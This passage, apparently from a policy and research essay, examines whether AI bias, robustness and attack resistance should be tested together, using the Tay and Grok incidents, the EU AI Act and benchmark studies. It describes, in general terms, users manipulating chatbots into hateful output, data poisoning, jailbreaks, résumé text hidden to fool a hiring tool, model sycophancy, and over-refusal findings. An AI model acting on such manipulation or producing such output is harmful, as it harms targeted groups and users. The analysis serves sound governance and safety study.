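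Checklists can reinforce this division of labor. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist for the European Union's AI Act, has separate items for accuracy, robustness tests and cybersecurity tests. Some need only a yes or no, and the loan model could get a yes on all of those.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 kinds of gap in companies' compliance with the Act. It lists missing pass marks, missing adversarial tests and unaddressed fairness risks separately, and has no entry for failing to test fairness under attack. Seven of the nine AI systems examined had gaps in more than one area. This suggests that gaps often occur together, but nine systems are too few to show how often, and the count doesn't show that one gap made another worse.

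Their software also accepts "not applicable" as an answer about fairness if the company explains that its system uses no demographic data. Amazon's hiring tool would have passed such a check, because it inferred gender from other details after the names were removed.

### Microsoft's Tay

Two public failures show how hostile users, a susceptible system and missing controls can combine. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* says Tay used people's replies to refine how it conversed. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported that Tay's website promised it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

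Users clearly played a part in Tay's offensive posts. eWEEK's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who blamed "a coordinated effort by some users." But the article also reports that Tay first parroted offensive remarks and later generated its own. The later remarks suggest that Tay had either learned from the abuse or already had the material to produce them, and Microsoft's public account doesn't make clear which.

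Peter Lee, then Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a "critical oversight" about the kind that occurred. Vanian (2016) reported the apology in the business press in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

Microsoft had tested Tay with diverse users and against abuse, but apparently not with many hostile people working together while it adapted to them. The company also had no effective check between what users taught Tay and what Tay could post to everyone else.

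### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored some old instructions. The instructions were to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. The update stayed live for 16 hours.

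Some users supplied extremist posts for Grok to imitate, and Musk complained that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget also reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references unprompted, so user manipulation can't be the whole explanation.

The underlying model's contribution is less clear. In its statement, xAI blamed the update and not the language model. But Musk wrote in a July 12 post that several hours of work on the instructions had not solved the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The post appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*.

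Both accounts could be right. xAI identified the harmful lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed. This can show that a line triggered the behavior, but not where the content came from. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so Grok must have taken that material from the posts it was answering or from its training. This fits the idea that later training had suppressed the model's biases and the instructions weakened that suppression.

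Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to xAI's instruction over the July 4 weekend that Grok not "shy away" from politically incorrect claims as another possible trigger. xAI's explanation concerns the older instructions, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each instruction contributed.

xAI could have run its ablations before the update, using threads full of hate speech as test inputs, but nothing in the explanation Engadget quotes indicates that it did. It could also have tried the update on a small share of users first. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of July 8, but xAI did not switch off the update until about 3 p.m.

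After the incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's new instructions. Publishing them lets outsiders inspect them, but it is a weak safeguard by itself, because the instruction about politically incorrect claims was already public before the worst posts appeared.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies plan much more thoroughly for preventing failures than for responding to them. Their policies have triggers for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, but remain "siloed by hazard category". Mengesha names psychological harm to vulnerable groups of users as one of the gaps. The paper proposes a public registry in which companies and governments would file their planned responses to specified scenarios in advance. An update that makes a chatbot hostile to a minority would be a reasonable scenario to include. Nobody has tried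 the registry, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies would bear the costs while others received most of the benefits.

### When biased output becomes training data

Tay's design contained a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects the data it later learns from. *Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) distinguishes reinforcing loops, which amplify an initial change, from balancing loops, which counteract it. A lender's model that rates a neighborhood as risky may reduce investment there, and the resulting poverty then seems to confirm the rating. Regular outside audits can act as a balancing loop. Tallam's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how fast such loops grow.

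appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool that is biased against one group and later trains on its own decisions. Whether its bias then grows depends on two quantities. Let s be the share of the new training data that comes from the tool itself, and suppose the rest comes from independent reviewers who treat the groups equally. Let a be the factor by which training exaggerates any gap in its data. It can exceed 1 because a strict cutoff may turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in who gets an interview. Then:

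Next gap = a × s × current gap

Suppose the tool shortlists 5 percentage points fewer people from one group than from an equally qualified other group, and a is 1.2.

| Times retrained | Gap, all data from the tool | Gap, half from independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 6.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 7.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 10.4 points | 0.6 points |

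The gap grows only if more than 83% of the data comes from the tool. If training copied the gap without exaggerating it, the gap would stay at 5 points even if the tool learned only from its own output. A feedback loop therefore doesn't always amplify bias, and a modest share of independent decisions can be enough to reduce the gap.

A feedback loop can also make a system less robust. Rejected applicants may stop applying or change how they write their résumés, so next year's applications differ from this year's. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among the causes of distribution shift, alongside events such as a hospital buying a new X-ray machine.

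Feedback loops also help attackers, who need to poison the data only once. If that creates a 5-point gap, the tool doubles it in four rounds, as the first column of the table shows. If the company measures accuracy by how well the tool agrees with its own past decisions, the score will stay high while the gap grows.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer than most laws to treating bias, robustness and attacks as connected. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves a safety function in regulated products, such as medical devices. The relevant provisions are Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, Article 13 on instructions for use, and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

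| Provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Article 9 | Give "due consideration" to how the requirements interact, and test against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Article 10 | Examine data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs, and take measures against it |
| Article 13 | State the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and give performance for specific groups "when appropriate" |
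| Article 15 | Make the system resilient to errors, poisoning and adversarial examples, and reduce biased feedback loops |

The phrase in Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a test of interactions, but it does not specify one. The bank's supplier could argue that it considered the interaction in writing, set a threshold of 94% and met it. These articles do not expressly require a separate threshold for each group.

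A regulator could reply that Article 9 also requires providers to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and that researchers have described unequal vulnerability to attack since at least 2020. A provider who never looked for this vulnerability would struggle to call it unforeseeable. This seems the better reading of Article 9, but it depends on interpretation. For most of the listed purposes, the provider assesses its own compliance, so a regulator might see the argument only after something had gone wrong.

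Article 15 links bias to robustness through feedback loops, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. That provision may not cover a hiring tool that its developer retrains and reissues every year, although Article 10 would still cover the tool's training data. Article 15's rule on attacks refers to "unauthorised third parties", which clearly includes hackers but may not include a job applicant who hides text in a résumé to fool the tool, since the applicant has permission to submit one. Article 9's duty to consider foreseeable misuse probably covers that case.

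The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A new Article 4a widens the exception for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The exception previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, but it now also covers organizations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI.

The organization must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not work, must not let other parties access the data it uses, and must delete that data once it has corrected the bias. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary.

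These conditions protect privacy, but they could make combined testing harder. An outside security firm might be unable to break down its attack results by ethnicity, because doing so would require access to the sensitive data. If the bank deleted the data after correcting a bias, it might be unable to check whether a later security update had brought the bias back. Article 4a doesn't specify whether a difference in vulnerability to attack counts as bias. Such a difference fits the ordinary meaning of the word, since one group gets worse protection.

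The omnibus specifies that the wider exception does not require users of high-risk systems, or providers and users of other AI, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so under Article 10.

### When the European duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties apply yet. The omnibus postponed the duties for the listed purposes from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A provider that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, until it changes the design significantly. A loan model could therefore stay on the market for years with an untested weakness.

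The EU cited missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the official "harmonised" standards are presumed to comply with the law, so the standards will largely determine what companies test. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

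Those standards could settle what Article 9 leaves open, for example by requiring attack results for each group. But their structure doesn't encourage this, because the topics are split across separate drafts. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, highlights a draft on accuracy and robustness in its guidance, while bias and cybersecurity each have their own. Unless the drafts refer to one another on this point, a company could follow all three without ever measuring attack results for each group.

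Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who wanted stronger testing could make the same criticism of the delay, because postponing a vague duty doesn't make it more precise.

Even when the duties take effect, they will not cover many systems. A face check that only confirms that an employee is who they claim to be, like the one on the office door, is exempt from the high-risk list. General chatbots on social networks aren't on the list either, so Articles 9, 10 and 15 would probably not have applied to Tay or Grok.

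Other parts of the Act may apply to such chatbots. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them adversarially for "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office authority over AI systems built into very large online platforms, with some exceptions. This clarifies who is responsible for supervising a chatbot like Grok, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether hostile users can turn the chatbot against a minority.

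### NIST and ISO/IEC

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including validity and reliability (which covers robustness), security and resilience, and fairness with harmful bias managed. It warns against addressing these characteristics one at a time, and does so more directly than any of the EU's articles. It also advises organizations to weigh the trade-offs in each setting and to be open about how they resolve them.

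Despite this warning, the framework's measurement section lists security and fairness as separate items for organizations to evaluate and document, and no item includes measuring fairness under attack. The bank could complete both evaluations and learn nothing about the 40%. NIST's later report on attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, goes further and recommends that developers measure other properties whenever they add a defence, but like the framework, it is only guidance.

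The international standards bodies ISO and IEC divide the subject in a similar way. Their 2020 overview of trustworthiness in AI, ISO/IEC TR 24028, discusses bias, robustness and security threats together. Separate, more detailed documents cover bias (TR 24027) and the robustness of neural networks (the 24029 series). TR stands for "technical report", which informs readers and sets no requirements.

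ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, does set requirements, and companies can be certified under it. A company must assess its AI risks, assign responsibilities and keep records, which would help with the bank's problem of nobody being answerable. But the standard leaves the choice of technical tests largely to the company, so a certificate doesn't show that anyone has tested a model's fairness under attack.

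This restraint is practical because the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten groups, five kinds of attack and four types of natural damage, there would be 200 combinations to test, each needing hundreds of examples. Requiring all of these tests for every system would be expensive and often pointless. A standard could instead require developers to test the combinations that their own risk assessment identifies as plausible, and to explain which ones they left out. Article 9 and the NIST framework are both compatible with such a rule, but neither explicitly includes it.

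### Institutions and laws that separate them

Some governments have instead divided these problems between institutions. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it priorities such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Britain still has equality law and regulators to enforce it. But the public body with the most expertise in attacking AI models no longer has a reason to break down its results by social group, and an equality regulator is unlikely to have the skills or access to run the attacks.

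The United States made a similar change. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with an emphasis on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The following month, the White House used its AI Action Plan to direct NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework.

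That direction doesn't mention harmful bias in general, so NIST could follow it and still keep fairness as one of the seven characteristics. How much the framework loses depends on what NIST counts as a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. An executive order from the same month requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. The order concerns political slant in a model's answers, not whether the model serves some groups worse than others.

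Several US states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and these laws focus on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

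Grok's antisemitic posts would almost certainly not have been reportable in California, because they did not involve harm of the kind or scale that the law covers. The EU's definition of a serious incident for high-risk systems is broader in that it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify without any deaths or physical damage.

A narrow focus on catastrophe is defensible because weapons and cyberattacks call for rare expertise, and a developer that must report everything may give less attention to the worst risks. Yet even a law that covers only catastrophes gives developers a reason to test by group. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but complies in Javanese, its average result across all languages may look safe even though anyone with a translation program can get the instructions. SB 53 lets developers decide how to assess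 such risks, so one that tested only in English could miss the weakness.

Other laws address bias but not attacks. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity each year. The auditor can do this using only ordinary applications, so a tool could pass every audit even if applicants from one group were far easier to sabotage, for example by a dishonest recruiter making small changes to their résumés.

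## The arguments for and against treating them as one problem

Treating bias, robustness and adversarial resilience as one problem could mean testing for them together, explaining them with one theory, or making one institution responsible for them. These don't have to go together. A bank could run joint tests without believing the failures have a common explanation, and researchers could find such an explanation without any company merging its fairness and security teams.

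### The argument, premise by premise

The usual argument for joint treatment has four premises:

1. Bias, poor robustness and weakness to attack often share causes.
2. A repair for one can make another worse.
3. Attackers look for the weakest group or the weakest property.
4. Separate teams test only for the failures they are responsible for.

If these are true, separate work will leave some failures that nobody tests for.

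Only the premise about shared causes would support a single theory, and it is only partly true. A shortcut feature such as the chest drain can produce all three failures, so a theory of shortcuts would explain an important part of the subject. But it would not explain a hiring tool that learns a prejudice recruiters everywhere share, which makes the tool biased but robust, or some attacks that exploit one network's quirks, which are unrelated to any group of people.

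Cresswell makes the fullest case for the premise about repairs, in a survey of five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are). Work on any one of these might harm any of the other four, which makes 20 possible kinds of harm, and Cresswell gives published evidence or an argument for each.

Some trade-offs are easy to overlook. In a 2019 study that Cresswell cites, all six of the defences tested against adversarial examples made it easier for an outsider to work out whose data the training set contained. Fairness guarantees can also have side effects. Some models return a list of possible answers that is long enough to include the right one at a set rate, such as 90% of the time. To guarantee that rate for every group, a developer has to lengthen the lists for any group whose lists include the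 right answer too rarely. People make more mistakes when they work from longer lists, so the guarantee can widen the gap between groups in the final decisions.

The survey doesn't show how often such harms occur, because Cresswell looked for harms and needed only one example to fill each of the 20 places. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions, including beneficial ones. For example, training a text classifier to give the same answer when gendered words are swapped can make it both more robust and fairer.

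In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) took 32 language models with a defence against one risk, such as harmful content, and measured how the defence had changed other risks to safety, fairness and privacy. Of 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant side effect, usually an increase in the other risk. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eight significant results, rather than the 128 found. In four cases where a risk had increased, they also gave the undefended model a similar amount of training on harmless data. The risk did not increase in the same way, so the defence itself was probably responsible.

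A significant effect can still be small. Some risks more than doubled, but doubling from 1% to 2% matters much less than doubling from 20% to 40%. Weak tests can also miss the effect. Meng and colleagues found side effects that appeared only when they used an attack designed to extract private data, not when they asked the model for it directly.

The premise about repairs supports only joint testing. In Cresswell's example, the compliance team at a fictional bank called SiloBank checks a credit card model and finds no bias. The privacy team then asks for better protection, so the developers retrain the model with differential privacy, whose clipping step can reduce a minority's influence on training. Nobody repeats the fairness test, and the new model rejects financially secure women. The auditors recommend breaking down the divisions between teams. But an automatic rerun of the fairness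 test, which Cresswell also faults the developers for not building, would have caught the problem without a reorganization.

Developers should measure progress differently because an attacker who can choose between several routes to the same goal will use whichever works best.

Suppose altered applications fool a bank's model 10% of the time for one group and 60% for another. A security team that halves the lower rate improves the average, but an attacker who targets the second group still succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker can also change which property they target. Meng and colleagues describe an attacker who finds that a defence blocks harmful instructions and tries to extract private data instead.

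This supports joint testing and having one manager who can move staff and money to the weakest point. It doesn't support a national institution for all three problems or a merged research field. It applies only to attackers who could get what they want by either route. Someone who just wants a loan, for example, has no use for another customer's private data.

The evidence that separate teams leave gaps consists mostly of examples, such as the separate checklist items and draft standards for the EU's AI Act. Developers' reports add some support. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked at what eight sets of model reports covered. Those for OpenAI's o1, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 included tests of safety and bias, but none of the eight included a test of robustness to distribution shift. Companies may run tests that they don't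 report.

Joint testing is therefore worth doing even if the three failures share no causes, because repairs can conflict, attackers can choose which failure to exploit, and the work is divided among different people.

Cresswell's practical advice is also mostly to test properties together. Cresswell says developers should list the properties that matter for a particular use, rank them, and measure all of them after changing the system to improve one. Cresswell accepts that some pairs of properties may be impossible to improve together. Sanderson and colleagues warn that developers may settle conflicts haphazardly by letting one principle dominate, and they could use a ranking to justify doing so. To prevent that, developers could also state in advance how much loss they will accept in each lower-ranked property.

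### Does improving one property improve the others?

Joint testing would matter less if general improvements to a model made it fairer, safer and more robust at once. Developers might hope for this from preference training, in which a language model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested this hope on four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Using about 100,000 examples from a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, they first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained them on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, using either of two algorithms. The table shows the average change from before the first stage to after the second.

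| Property | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognize that 983 actions are wrong | 31% fewer errors |
| Stereotypes | Say whether 1,152 stereotyped statements are true | Agreement up 150% |
| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy down 25% |
| Privacy | Keep 1,800 pieces of personal information secret | Leakage up 12% |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 provocative sentences | No clear change |

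These are relative changes. On the ethics test, for example, the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%. The models' agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during the imitation stage, while most of the increase in privacy leaks came from the later stage.

Two of the tests may exaggerate the contrast between ethics and bias. In the stereotype test, "yes" is always the biased answer. The ethics test asks whether an action is against human morality, and "yes" is always the right answer because every action in it is wrong. A model that said "yes" more often would seem to become both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that the increase in bias comes from sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, but they treat the ethics result as a real improvement. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test and reversed stereotypes to the stereotype test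 would show how much of each change comes from the model's tendency to agree.

Still, a model that agrees with any stereotype a user suggests can do harm, regardless of why it agrees. The results are good evidence that preference training does not automatically improve everything. They provide little evidence about robustness, which was not one of the five properties.

Kini and colleagues ran a similar comparison for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Their models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the developers had trained each one by imitation of written reasoning, reinforcement learning, or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's output.

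| Model | Toxicity score | Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompt | Stereotyped answers, prompt encouraging bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 17.7% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| After imitation | 41.9% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 14.4% | 11.2% |
| After distillation | 20.3% | 10.5% | 8.8% |

Kini and colleagues' summary chart shows losses in all six properties they tested, but it combines the safety result from distillation, the stereotype result from reinforcement learning and the other four from imitation. The results for each method are more mixed. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal private data, imitation raised the leak rate from 22.4% to 82.7%, while distillation lowered it to 5.1%.

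The direction can also depend on the model. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), safer models were generally less biased, but Gemma became more biased as it became safer, and Mistral showed the opposite pattern.

For stronger models, the best available evidence compares finished products. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 English-language tests on 121 models and combined the results into nine scores out of 100, where higher is better. Three pairs of successive models in their results show how much fairness and privacy changed as jailbreak resistance improved:

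| Older and newer model | Jailbreak resistance | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 51.4 → 90.2 | 67.5 → 68.8 | 91.1 → 69.4 |
| Claude 3.5, Claude 4.5 | 70.5 → 98.5 | 61.5 → 62.7 | 80.8 → 78.7 |
| Grok 3, Grok 4 | 47.4 → 73.2 | 60.9 → 61.5 | 67.4 → 68.4 |

Jailbreak resistance rose by 26 to 39 points, while fairness rose by about one point each time. The newer models differ from the older ones in many ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one change. But it doesn't support the hope that better defences against jailbreaks will make a model fairer in ordinary use. Such defences might still make it harder to get biased answers from the model with a hostile prompt, which these fairness tests don't measure.

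Deniz and colleagues found that, across all their models, robustness to adversarial changes in a text had a correlation of 0.75 with robustness to unusual writing styles. This supports treating the two as closely related. However, both tests use simple language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, so general skill at such tasks could explain part of the correlation.

Fairness is less closely related to the rest. In the published scores of the 20 top-ranked models, the correlation between fairness and jailbreak resistance is only about 0.04. Between fairness and adversarial robustness it is 0.53, but it drops almost to zero without Gemini 3 and two Gemma 4 models, all made by Google. (Looking only at top-ranked models tends to lower such correlations, because a model with one weak score needs a strong one elsewhere to make the list.)

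The largest drop in robustness that Deniz and colleagues report may be partly an artifact. Distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reduced a small model's adversarial robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. They argue that the small model copied its teacher's answers too exactly and became brittle. But questions in these tests usually have two or three possible answers, so guessing would score far above 2.6. The model may have failed to give usable answers, perhaps because its reasoning exceeded the test's length limit.

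### A combined score can hide trade-offs

If joint treatment means one trust score for each model, it can conceal the conflicts it was supposed to reveal. Two models in Deniz and colleagues' ranking tie at 80.0 overall:

| Model | Fairness | Adversarial robustness | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.0 | 75.2 | 73.6 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 98.5 | 78.7 |

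A company that screens job applicants and one that runs a public chatbot should probably not choose the same model. Deniz and colleagues recalculated the ranking for six uses, such as healthcare and coding, by weighting the nine scores differently. Among the top 15 models, switching from one use to another reversed the order of 27% of pairs on average, and GPT-4o's rank varied by 13 places.

This is a good objection to averaging, but joint testing doesn't require an average. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) suggests a benchmark in which a model must resist jailbreaks and satisfy a group fairness requirement at the same time. With a separate pass mark for each, a high score on one couldn't compensate for a low score on the other. The benchmark would also have to measure fairness during the attack, or it would miss a weakness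 like the one in the bank's loan model.

### Fairness involves contested values

People disagree about what fairness requires, but nearly everyone wants a bank to resist fraud. Sanderson and colleagues describe two conflicting definitions of fairness. In one, the fairest model makes the fewest errors overall, and in the other, it has similar error rates for every group.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a lender's applicants. One model is wrong about 12% of that group and 2% of everyone else, for an overall error rate of 3%. Another is wrong about 5% of each. The model with the 3% rate is better under the first definition, but the one with equal rates is better under the second, and no experiment can settle which definition is right. If an attack succeeds half as often against one model as against the other in every group, though, the more resistant model is better in that respect under both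 definitions.

A theory of how models learn can't establish which differences between people are fair, which is a strong reason not to expect a single theory of robustness, bias and adversarial resilience. It is a much weaker reason to test them separately, because a tester can report how often an attack succeeds against each group and leave the lender, its customers and regulators to argue about what to do.

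Resistance to attack also involves value judgments, though usually less openly. Someone has to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse before anyone can count a jailbreak as a success. A developer with a limited budget must also choose between preventing the most attacks overall and protecting the worst-protected group first, which is a question about fairness.

### Resources and politics

Treating the properties as one problem could spread money and expertise too thinly. To the objection that integrating so many properties is unrealistic, Cresswell replies that developers can set priorities and watch for unexpected effects instead of optimizing everything. Checking repairs is also manageable. With five properties there are 20 possible harms, because repairing any one could harm each of the other four, but a developer who repairs one property only has to repeat the tests for the other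 four. Testing every combination of group, attack and condition would take far more work.

Roytburg and Miller describe two related complaints that researchers make about each other's fields. The "distraction argument" is that work on unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. The "scoping argument" is that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. A joint program might have both problems. Some of its funders might think it too speculative, and some of its engineers might not know what to build.

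A combined program might also inherit each field's political opponents. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) acknowledge in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that researchers can help protect their funding from political polarization by avoiding the other field's disputes. The recent changes to the UK's AI institute and to NIST's risk framework make this a practical concern. A program that presented attack testing and fairness as inseparable could lose support for both.

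A modest form of joint testing would avoid much of this political risk. For example, which customers a fraudster can impersonate most easily is an ordinary security question, and a team can answer it without adopting a theory of social justice. This wouldn't work for every kind of bias, since a hiring tool can discriminate without any attacker.

### Much of the evidence comes from small models

Li and colleagues studied models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Kini and colleagues studied models with up to 14 billion. Most experiments on conflicts between repairs used image classifiers or simple models of tabular data. A much larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy several requirements at once, so these conflicts could shrink or disappear.

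Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found that size alone did not make models more trustworthy in the areas that got worse. Newer results from Deniz and colleagues provide some support, as size seems to bring little improvement beyond a certain point. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only to 76.3 at 27 billion. However, the overall score is an average of nine scores, so it doesn't show whether the conflicts between them persist.

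Across all 121 models, small and large, Deniz and colleagues found that models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two scores. However, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no link between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models. The −0.39 correlation doesn't show whether the trade-off is weaker in the largest models, and correlations between finished models can't show how a particular repair changed a model. The companies that train the largest models could find out by testing them for bias, robustness and resistance to attack before and after each stage of training.

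The objection therefore counts against any claim that the conflicts are inevitable. It is a weaker argument against joint testing, because a developer who doesn't know whether a fix will have side effects has a reason to check for them.

### How divided the research is

Research on these subjects is spread across several communities. Two recent studies compare AI ethics, which includes most work on fairness, with AI safety, in which they include robustness, attacks and catastrophic risks.

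Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of these contained keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. If authors who worked only on safety or only on ethics had chosen collaborators at random, the share would have been about half.

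Other figures in the study suggest that the separation is less complete. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 had work spanning both fields. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. Both shares are below the overall figure of 83.1%, which probably leaves out many collaborations with authors who work across both fields.

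Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few authors having very many collaborators rather than from the divide between the fields. Five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is better evidence of separation.

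Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say instead of who wrote them. They collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research, and used a language model to score how far each one engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They then sorted the papers into four modes of engagement, leaving out 19 that had no full text available:

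| Mode | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Work in one field without addressing its tensions with the other | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Place both fields' concerns side by side without examining how they conflict | 72 |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreements and work on a shared problem | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 32 |

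The 95.4% doesn't measure hostility or neglect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions, but a text score can't measure intentions. A paper on a faster method for finding adversarial examples may not need to discuss AI ethics. Their sample also leaves out papers on fairness and attacks that appeared only at general machine-learning conferences.

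None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness and adversarial resilience, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. Papers that engaged with both fields mostly discussed values and governance. They also mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than other papers did and worked on methods for reducing it less often, but both of these differences could be due to chance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for connecting research problems, not for merging the two communities or reconciling their philosophies. A merger may not be feasible, since the communities have different priorities and funding sources, and it could be harmful if it suppressed useful disagreement. They accept that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, coexistence can help build coalitions, and disengagement can let researchers concentrate on technical work.

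They recommend systematically studying how safeguards from the two fields interact, and who is harmed when those safeguards conflict, as one of the shared problems. They cite an earlier finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups. Fairness and security researchers could study such cases together by agreeing on the models, groups and attacks to test, without first agreeing on which risks from AI matter most.
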